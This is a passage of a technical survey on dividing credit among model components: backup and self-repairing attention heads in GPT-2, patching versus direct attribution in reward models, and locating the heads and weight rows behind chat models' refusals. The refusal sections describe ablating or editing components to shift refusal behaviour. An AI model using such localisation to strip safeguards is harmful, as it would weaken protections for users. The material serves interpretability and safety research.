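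Without noise, the softmax had the largest error and by far the most false credit, because it gives every task a small share of everything. For the same reason, it missed fewer hours of real contributions, 25.7 against 58.1 for hard assignment. Because its shares are never exactly zero, anyone using them to decide which components to remove has to choose a separate cutoff below which a share counts as none.

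The market produces exact zeros and still divides shared work, but it was the least accurate rule once the scores were noisy. Competition between bidders turns small differences in scores into large differences in shares, much as a low temperature does. Ishbulatov proposes adding a smoothing term and increasing it with the noise, but hasn't developed an efficient algorithm for this. The market's guaranteed limit is also looser than the results suggest. This limit is a task's planned hours divided by the reserve rate, so at the rate of 0.25 used in the tests, it is four times the planned hours.

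Optimal transport's advantage over the softmax depends on knowing how much credit each task can plausibly receive. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of that limit. An attention softmax doesn't limit the total credit a token receives from all later positions, which is how the first token can accumulate so much. Capping each token's total would prevent this, but the cap would be one more choice that the measurements don't determine.

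## Attention heads that replace one another in GPT-2

Inside a single attention head, the softmax lets one position make up for the loss of another. Whole heads can also replace one another. The best-documented case comes from the name task in the earlier sections, called indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

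In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They measured its success by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

### Seven classes of heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output to 26 of these heads. They call the 26 heads a circuit, meaning the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, both numbered from zero.

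| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | such as 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | such as 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before |
| Induction | such as 5.5 | Signal the same repetition by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
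| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The circuit contains both kinds of interaction. A name mover copies the right name only if the S-inhibition heads steer it, so heads at successive steps resemble an AND game. The duplicate-token and induction heads deliver the same signal by two routes, and the backups duplicate the name movers, so both pairs resemble OR games. The MLP layers seem to be partly redundant too. The model still did the task well when any single layer after the first was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed.

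### Noising and denoising

Activation patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising runs the clean prompt, gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt, and records what breaks. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt, gives one component its clean activation, and records what comes back. If v is the strength of the behaviour when a given set of components is clean, then:

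noising effect of A = v(all) − v(all except A)

denoising effect of A = v(A) − v(none)

The first is leave-one-out and the second is add-one-in, so noising misses OR structures and denoising misses AND structures.

Later components depend on earlier ones, which complicates dividing credit among them. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that both are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. If the neuron instead recomputed its activation from corrupted inputs, adding it alone would not restore the answer. The value function therefore depends on which of these cases counts as the neuron being present.

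### What faithful and complete circuits must contain

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate each input contributes separately, so the interaction term is zero. They call a circuit faithful if it can do the task when everything outside it is corrupted, and complete if the model can't do the task once the circuit is removed. For a gate with two incoming connections, the smallest circuits must contain:

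| Gate | Faithful circuit | Complete circuit | Noising finds both? | Denoising finds both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both | either one | yes | no |
| OR | either one | both | no | yes |
| ADDER | both | both | yes | yes |

These results assume that each gate feeds directly into the output. They imply that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour is often the wrong set of parts to delete when trying to remove that behaviour. In the name task, a faithful circuit can include the name movers and leave out every backup.

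How much a method misses also depends on how it searches. Gradient methods that use noising to score all connections at once miss both inputs to an OR gate. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and keeps one input, because the second becomes necessary once the first is gone.

Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for one function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that were all necessary.

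### Self-repair

When a component is removed from a model, later components often partly compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with its ablation effect. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The ablation effect is how much that logit changes when the head is ablated and the later components recompute their outputs.

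self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their illustration, a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda measured the direct effect and the ablation effect of every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads had larger direct effects than ablation effects, and the same was true in later layers of several other models. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that later components restored about 70% of a lost effect, but Rushing and Nanda found that the restored share was not constant. The repair was slight on some tokens and exceeded the loss on others, where the prediction improved without the head.

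In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Some self-repair happens without a backup head. Ablating a head usually shrinks the model's final vector, so the last normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair.

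Heads that oppose the behaviour can also contribute to self-repair. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, head 10.7 lowers that word's logit. Ablating the name movers makes the prediction of "Mary" weaker, so 10.7 and 11.10 suppress it less. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair after the ablation. The backups, by contrast, attend more to the copied name after the ablation, because the name movers normally reduce that attention.

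### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups from measurements in two states of the model:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the next-token probabilities change.
2. Ablate the three name movers, then ablate the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Score the candidate by how much its effect grew.

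The method measures a candidate head's leave-one-out effect in two contexts. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in this effect equals the sum of all interaction terms that link the candidate to the removed heads. With three removed heads, there are seven such terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method gives their sum without measuring any separately.

They also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model. No score based only on these can distinguish the two heads. The Shapley value can, because it also averages over subsets without the name movers. But it combines the importance a head has before the name movers are removed with the importance it gains afterward.

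The test was to rank 141 heads so that the eight known backups came first. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| State of the model | Score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Ablating one head | 0.603 |
| Intact | Best gradient-based score | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Ablating one more head | 0.758 |
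| Both | Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured. A gradient-based score computed in both states reached an AUC of 0.938. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at similar depths, and the AUC averaged only 0.40 across the 16 best matches.

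A ranking can have a high AUC even if some heads near the top aren't backups. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the list, was 0.557 out of 1, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-state score. Still, the top eight heads account for much of the repair. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze these eight at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27.

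They also tested whether the circuit now loses as much as the whole model when the name movers are removed. The gap between the two losses was 0.47 without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Selecting heads only by their effect after the removal gave a smaller gap, 0.18, but removing those heads had side effects on the output that removing the documented backups did not.

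The method's main practical limit is that its user must already know the primary heads. The evidence is also weaker outside this circuit. In twelve further tests on four mechanisms, the score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### A profile of three numbers for each head

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the circuit. They replaced the output of each absent head with its average. Each head can join 512 subsets of the other nine, and from these 512 gains they report three numbers:

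- Unique: the smallest gain from adding the head to any subset.
- Redundant: the head's solo effect minus the smallest gain.
- Synergistic: the largest gain minus the solo effect.

The three add up to the head's largest gain, so this is not a way of dividing the total effect among the heads. Its advantage is that it separates cases in which the Shapley value is the same:

| Game with two causes | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
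|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Each adds ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

For seven of the ten heads in GPT-2, the profile and the solo effect were:

| Head | Class | Solo effect | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
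| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

Head 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.24 when the other nine are absent, probably because nothing then steers it away from "John". In its best context it raises the difference by 0.78, so its synergy is 0.78 + 0.24 = 1.02. Ranking the heads by solo effect would put this name mover last.

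Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching overlooks heads such as 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11. That is true of the solo effect, which they treat as the patching score. The more common test removes one head from an intact model. This measures a different one of the 512 gains, and the profile doesn't single it out. The smallest and largest gains may also come from contexts that no engineer would create, such as a model with six of the ten heads missing.

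Aghilar and colleagues' results for pairs of heads partly match the heads' known roles. The duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5, which give the same signal, were the most redundant pair. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence, showed the most synergy. But average synergy was higher than average redundancy for pairs of name movers (0.27 and 0.17) and pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.20 and 0.04), which conflicts with Aghilar and colleagues' description of heads within a class as mainly redundant.

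The solo effects also depend on which heads count as causes. In a second analysis Aghilar and colleagues used 26 heads, so 25 were absent when they measured each one alone:

| Head | Class | Solo effect among 10 heads | Solo effect among 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.62 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.02 |
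| 10.7 | Negative name mover | not included | 1.05 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | not included | 1.17 |

Of the 26 heads, the two negative name movers have the highest solo effects and two of the regular name movers have the lowest. This is probably because, without the S-inhibition heads, the model favours the repeated name, and the negative heads suppress whichever name the model favours. In the intact model, the negative heads have the opposite effect, and the logit difference rose sharply when Wang and colleagues patched the direct paths from these two heads to the output.

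### The three-way XOR theorem

Aghilar and colleagues also prove that scores for pairs of causes can miss an interaction completely. Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A random value replaces any absent input, so the expected output is ½ unless all three inputs are present, in which case it is 0 or 1. The interaction terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore 0, and the term for all three is ½ or −½.

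One family of pair scores counts only the pair's own interaction term, so it gives every pair 0. Another spreads the three-way term over the pairs, so each pair gets a score of ¼ or −¼ that looks like an ordinary two-way interaction. The three-number profile, which measures the reduction in prediction error, gives each input a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of ½.

Aghilar and colleagues state that this is an exact failure in one minimal example and doesn't show that pair scores must fail on all data. The problem arises when all the interaction is among three or more causes. Reporting the three-way term would also solve it. The profile also doesn't show how many partners a synergy involves, so a member of a two-way AND game and a member of a three-way AND game both get 0, 0 and 1.

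They name two further limits. The profile depends on what replaces an absent cause, and they don't claim that any replacement is the only correct one. When there are too many subsets to test them all, the estimated uniqueness may be too high but never too low, because the subset that gives the lowest value may not have been tested.

### Slaying the Hydra

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take their solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it, so leave-one-out gives her no credit even though her throw broke the bottle. One way to give her credit is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

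For a neural network, this means corrupting some heads while pinning later heads, called witnesses, to their activations from the clean run, so the backups can't respond. With plain noising, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the scores were 1.16 and 0.60, averaged over many choices of which heads to pin.

Pinning changes the value function but not the splitting rule. A different splitting rule probably could not have reversed the order. If the name movers count as one cause and the backups as another, the difference between their credits is the same under leave-one-out, add-one-in, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. Noising puts the backups ahead by 0.60, so all four rules would put them ahead by the same amount.

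The pinned score measures what the name movers contributed while the other heads behaved as they did on that run, whereas plain noising measures what happens when someone actually removes the name movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built JuntaLearner, a method that searches for sets of heads. It draws sets at random, corrupts each one, and makes heads more likely to be drawn again if they were in the sets whose corruption did the most damage. On GPT-2 it starts with sets of 20 heads and works down to single heads. The early, large sets can include a name mover together with its backups.

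They compared its rankings with others on three measures. Removal is how much of the behaviour disappears when the top heads are corrupted. Faithfulness is how much remains when everything else is corrupted. Specificity is the removal score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The scores are averages over five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B), with more weight given to small circuits.

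| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising single heads, signed scores | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Noising single heads, absolute scores | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat ordinary leave-one-out. The first row has an unfair advantage because it takes the best of many settings for each measure. Keeping or dropping the sign of the leave-one-out score made a larger difference. Ranking heads by absolute score probably puts those that oppose the behaviour near the top, and removing them strengthens the behaviour. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. On Llama, it took at most 16 minutes per task, while noising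 every head took up to 97 minutes.

Matryoshka Attribution learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit, the same procedure used to measure faithfulness. It beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, but did worse on removal in twelve. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result that faithful and complete circuits need different connections.

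Pinning witnesses worsened the search on GPT-2 and Llama, lowering all three scores. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but worsened the other two scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that many backup heads in Qwen3 may serve several functions, but they did not test this. Scoring heads while preventing backups from responding has a drawback when the goal is to find heads to remove, because the backups will respond once those heads are actually removed.

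### Which heads to remove

An engineer who wanted GPT-2 to stop completing these sentences correctly would get a different target from each score:

| Score | Heads it favours | Result of removing only those heads |
|---|---|---|
| Noising with witnesses | Name movers | Backups preserve most of the behaviour |
| Plain noising of each group | Backups | Name movers still copy the name |
| Add-one-in among 26 heads | Negative name movers | The behaviour probably gets stronger |
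| Conditional co-ablation | Backups | Name movers still copy the name |

Conditional co-ablation avoids the mistake if the engineer uses it as intended, by removing the heads it ranks highest along with the name movers. Add-one-in would cause the largest mistake, since it favours heads that work against the behaviour in the intact model.

The unique scores suggest a different target. Among the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues tested exhaustively, all four S-inhibition heads, the induction head and the duplicate-token head have positive unique scores. Removing any one of them lowers the logit difference by at least 0.13, whichever of the other nine are present. All three name movers have negative scores, so removing one does not always lower the logit difference. These results cover only combinations of the heads in the analysis, and the guaranteed drop for head 8.6 falls from 0.32 to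 0.02 when the analysis includes 26 heads.

Heads early in the circuit may also serve other tasks. On Qwen3, one gradient-based ranking matched the best methods on removal in four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three. The same heads ranked near the top for different tasks, so removing them disabled the target behaviour by damaging parts the model uses for many other things.

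## Components credited with a reward model's scores and a chat model's refusals

Some of the attention heads GPT-2 uses in the name task work in sequence, and only the last ones write the answer. This creates a problem for dividing credit, even in a chain of two components. Suppose an early component writes nothing to the output itself but sends a signal to a late one, which adds 1 to the output only if it receives the signal.

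| Method | Early component | Late component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating one at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Direct attribution credits each component with what it writes to the output. Ablation gives each of the two components full credit because removing either one reduces the output to 0. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) recommends Shapley methods because removing one feature at a time misses synergy. But in a chain, as in any AND game, removing one component at a time counts the synergy twice.

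### Different effects or different shares?

There are two ways to describe direct attribution, depending on what counts as the late component being present, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. If the component keeps its activation from the original run, it produces the full effect alone, so every rule gives it all the credit. Direct attribution then measures a different effect from ablation.

If the late component instead recomputes its output from whatever reaches it, the chain is an AND game, and direct attribution divides the same effect differently, giving the early component 0 and the late one 1. Adding the components in the order the network runs them gives the same split.

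This holds for any number of components whose outputs the network adds up. If only the first few are present, each receives the same input as in the full run and produces the same output. Adding the next component changes the total by exactly that component's output. Direct attribution is therefore a random-order rule with all the probability on one order, while ablation applies leave-one-out to the same value function. In a simple chain, the two methods can disagree solely because they divide credit differently.

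### Direct attribution and patching in reward models

Developers often train a chat model to produce responses that score highly with a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response. The chat model can therefore pick up any mistaken preference in the reward model. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways of finding the parts responsible for the score in two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

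Each model has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, making 64 components. Direct attribution multiplies what each component adds at the last token by the weights that produce the score. The results add up to the score, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. A component's credit for a pair of responses is the difference between its contributions to the preferred and rejected responses' scores. The patching test used noising (leave-one-out), with the preferred response as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, and measured the effect as the change in the score.

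Nadaf ranked the components by the absolute size of each result and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Quality judged | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the top three components were entirely different:

| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
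| 1 | Last MLP (5.60) | First MLP (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP (1.90) | Second MLP (11.53) |
| 3 | Third-to-last MLP (0.91) | First attention block (6.09) |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, probably because patching all the components took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for attribution. Attribution was run on 200 pairs for each of these three qualities, and in both models the last MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of those pairs.

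The rule for dividing credit explains part of the disagreement. Every later component depends on the first layers, so leave-one-out credits those layers with everything that goes wrong after they are patched. Direct attribution gives that credit to the later components that write the score.

But the splitting rule can't explain why patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to parallel paths that compensate. That could be true of most components, but only a normalisation and the scoring weights follow the last MLP, so no later component can make up for a change in its output. A more likely cause is the way the library handles responses of different lengths. It replaces activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps the original activation. Patching the last MLP then can't change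 the score, because the model computes the score from that token.

The first MLP's effect of 30.31 is also suspicious, because Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness differed by only 6.4 on average. Patching probably did more than replace a good response's signal with a bad one's. It combined the words of one response with first-layer activations computed from another, which could disrupt all later computation. Both problems affect the value function, so they would also affect Shapley values computed from the same patches.

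An engineer trying to correct a model's mistaken preference would start with the last layers if they used direct attribution and the first layers if they used patching. Even if the first layers do affect the preference, they are a poor target because the model also needs them to process unrelated text.

### Scoring one head or a group of heads

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and some researchers have credited this behavior to a few attention heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score a head by ablating it and measuring how much the model's prediction changes on a harmful request:

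score of head h = D( p with all heads ‖ p without h )

Here p is the probability distribution over the next token, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is leave-one-out, and the effect it measures is how far the prediction moves from the original when the head is ablated. It is never negative, so a head that works against refusal could score as highly as one that supports it. Zhou and colleagues treat any large change as a move away from refusal because refusals are worded consistently. For a whole set of requests, they instead measure how far ablating the head rotates the main directions of the model's final activations.

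They also search for a group of heads. Starting with an empty group, they ablate each remaining head together with the heads already chosen, and add the head that gives the largest combined change. They repeat this, usually stopping at five heads or fewer.

The two methods can identify different heads when heads depend on or can substitute for one another. Suppose heads A and B form a chain that adds 4 to the strength of refusal only if both are present. Heads C and D overlap in function, so C alone adds 5 and D alone adds 3, but together they add only 6.

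| Head | Loss when ablated alone | Further loss once A is gone | Further loss once A and C are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | – |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Heads A, B and C have the top three single-head scores and together account for 7 of the total 10. The group search can start with A or B, since they tie. If it starts with A, it adds C and D, and these three heads account for all 10. It skips B because B has no effect once A is gone, and it adds D because D matters more once C is gone.

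The group search can still miss heads that are perfect substitutes. If C and D could each supply the full 6 alone, removing only one would have no effect, so nothing would lead the search to pick either of them first. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy may make some safety heads look unimportant.

How a head is ablated also affects which heads get the highest scores. One method makes the head attend equally to every position it can draw on. The other keeps the head's attention pattern but shrinks its output almost to nothing. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the ten highest-scoring heads under the two methods barely overlapped. The scoring rule was the same, so the difference comes from how each method removes a head.

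In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticize such searches for identifying isolated heads or neurons instead of a complete circuit. They give every unit an on-off switch and train all the switches together, rewarding a close match to the full model's output and penalizing every unit left on. Their circuit for safe behavior contained 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. This method avoids adding heads one at a time, but its penalty favors the smallest faithful circuit, so it leaves out backup components.

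### How far safety-relevant sets overlap

Different attribution methods can select mostly different parts of a model and still achieve the same result. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of chat models that suppress refusal, so that setting them to zero would make the model refuse more. Each part was a row of a weight matrix, which computes one number. They scored the rows by how much they affected the model's preference for opening with a refusal rather than with agreement, and compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones.

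Integrated gradients and AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses the half rule, placed mostly different rows in their top 1%. Across four models, the number of rows in both lists was only 3–6% of the number in either list, so about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows in one list were also in the other. Random lists would share about one in 100.

Yet either list could make a model refuse more. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the rows chosen by the attribution methods raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%. In a comparison on hate requests, editing the rows chosen by AttnLRP gave a refusal rate of 81%, while editing random rows from the same layers gave an average of 27%. The choice of rows therefore mattered, but more than one choice worked. Eswar and colleagues conclude that a list can be sufficient without being necessary or unique. The edits also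 made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous and lowered its accuracy on math problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

Other research keeps the method fixed and changes the data. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each of several published methods to ten datasets of harmful requests. For each method, they divided the number of parts selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one. They repeated the calculation after excluding parts that also ranked highly on ordinary requests.

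| Parts scored | Overlap of ten sets | After excluding generally useful parts |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by change in loss | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Single weights, by change in output | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights added in fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for single weights, different cutoffs. A part counts as shared only if all ten datasets select it, so one unusual dataset can lower the overlap considerably. For neurons in Llama 3 8B, the overlap in the last column fell by 3.3% when the tenth dataset resembled the others and by 23.7% when it came from a different source.

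Developers might want to freeze these parts so that later training doesn't weaken a model's refusals. Because the overlap is low, a region found with one dataset could leave out much of what another dataset would select. Published results conflict on whether freezing such regions preserves safe behavior. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over the same function, in which case freezing even a well-chosen region might not be enough.

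### How the replacement changes the effect

Researchers can rarely check an attribution method against every component in a large language model. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) did this in a much smaller network, a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows the anatomy of real flies. Dhawan removed each of the model's 604 types of connection between cell types in turn and measured the relative change in the strength of the model's motion signal along a fixed direction.

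A removed connection's signal needs a replacement, and Dhawan compared three: zero, the connection's average signal on other movies, and its signal from a different motion stimulus. To see why this matters, suppose connection A has an average signal of 10 and a signal of 11 on the test movie, while B has an average of 0 and a signal of 3. If the output changes by 1 for each unit of signal, their effects are:

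| Replacement | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11 | 3 |
| Average signal | 1 | 3 |

Whether leave-one-out ranks A or B first depends on whether it replaces a component's output with zero or with its average. Using the average removes only the variation in A's output, while zeroing also removes its steady signal.

Dhawan then tested how well a fast gradient-based method predicted the measured effects. The usual form of the method estimates the effect of replacing a signal with zero. A corrected form subtracts the estimated effect of the replacement signal. The table averages results over ten trained versions of the fly model and two kinds of motion. The AUC measures how well the method ranks the true top 20 connections above the rest.

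| Replacement assumed by the method | Replacement used in the test | Rank correlation | AUC | True top 20 found in the method's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Zero | Average | 0.13 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Average | Average | 0.87 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Zero | Different stimulus | 0.12 | 0.943 | 48% |
| Different stimulus | Different stimulus | 0.79 | 0.961 | 57% |

Using the wrong replacement almost eliminated the correlation but left the most important connections near the top of the ranking. A mismatched ranking may therefore be good enough to decide where to look first, but not to estimate the size of an intervention's effect.

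Even the true single-connection effects didn't identify a small working circuit. Dhawan set all other connections to zero and needed a median of 320 connections, added in order of their measured effects, to reproduce the model's behavior on most test movies. When the other connections were instead set to their average signals on the same movie, a search found much smaller sets that seemed to work in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The average signals carried information about the movie, so the small sets didn't have to compute the answer.

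### What an auditor can conclude from one ranking

A single ablation ranking can show that removing a particular component changes the behavior, at least for the prompts and the replacement tested. An auditor who wants to claim more needs further evidence:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A low-ranked component is irrelevant | Its effect after the top-ranked components are removed |
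| These components are the only ones responsible | Other datasets and methods, and a search for different sets that work as well |
| Freezing these components will protect the behavior | A test of the behavior after further training |
| The score measures the named behavior | An experiment that varies other possible explanations separately |

A ranking can stay the same when an auditor repeats the analysis and still be wrong about which components matter. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by their average activation and got nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (a correlation of 0.994). But when they removed the 30% of rows ranked least important, the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

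*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows that a ranking can mislead even when several checks seem to support it. The method it tests credits attention heads with social bias by comparing their activity in fair and unfair answers. One step in the method's published description could be read two ways, and the two readings produced lists that shared only two of ten heads. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the head scores also correlated at −0.950 with scores based only on answer length, which suggested that the method was measuring length rather than bias.

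Alam ruled that out by asking the same questions with an instruction to answer briefly. Length then explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores. Across four kinds of prompt, the choice of prompt explained 64%. Ablating a set of heads credited with bias never reduced unfair answers.

Alam also found that comparing a chosen set with one random set is too weak a test. After ablations of random heads from the same layers, the share of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%, so a chosen set with no real effect could look very effective next to a random set at the high end of that range. Broken output can also make an ablation look effective. One ablation seemed to reduce unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points but also made 31% of the answers impossible to classify.

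## Valuing training examples that duplicate one another

Data valuation applies the same splitting rules to training examples instead of components. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the goal as dividing credit and blame for a model's behavior among the examples it learned from. A company could use the results to pay the people who supply its data, choose which examples to keep, or find the ones that caused an error. Redundancy is hard to avoid because large datasets usually contain many examples that carry the same information.

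### Weights by subset size

The causes are training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, minus the performance of an untrained model. Performance might mean accuracy on separate validation questions. Each subset requires training another model, so researchers usually estimate credits from a sample of subsets.

Let Δ_k(i) be the average gain from adding example i to a subset of k other examples. With n examples in total, every semivalue has the form

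credit of i = Σ w_k · Δ_k(i), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

where the weights w_k are never negative and add up to 1. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, compare three of the rules below, and leave-one-out is the fourth. C(n−1, k) is the number of subsets of size k that the other examples can form.

- Leave-one-out: w_k is 1 for k = n − 1 and 0 for every other size.
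- Data Shapley: w_k = 1/n.
- Data Banzhaf: w_k = C(n−1, k) / 2^(n−1).
- Beta Shapley: w_k = C(n−1, k) · B(k+β, n−k−1+α) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function and α and β are parameters. Setting both to 1 gives Data Shapley, and a larger α favors small subsets.

For five examples, the weights are:

| Other examples present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
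| Data Shapley | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Data Banzhaf concentrates its weight on subsets containing about half the dataset, and does so more strongly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 examples, over 99% of the weight falls on subsets of 450 to 550 examples.

### Credit for k copies

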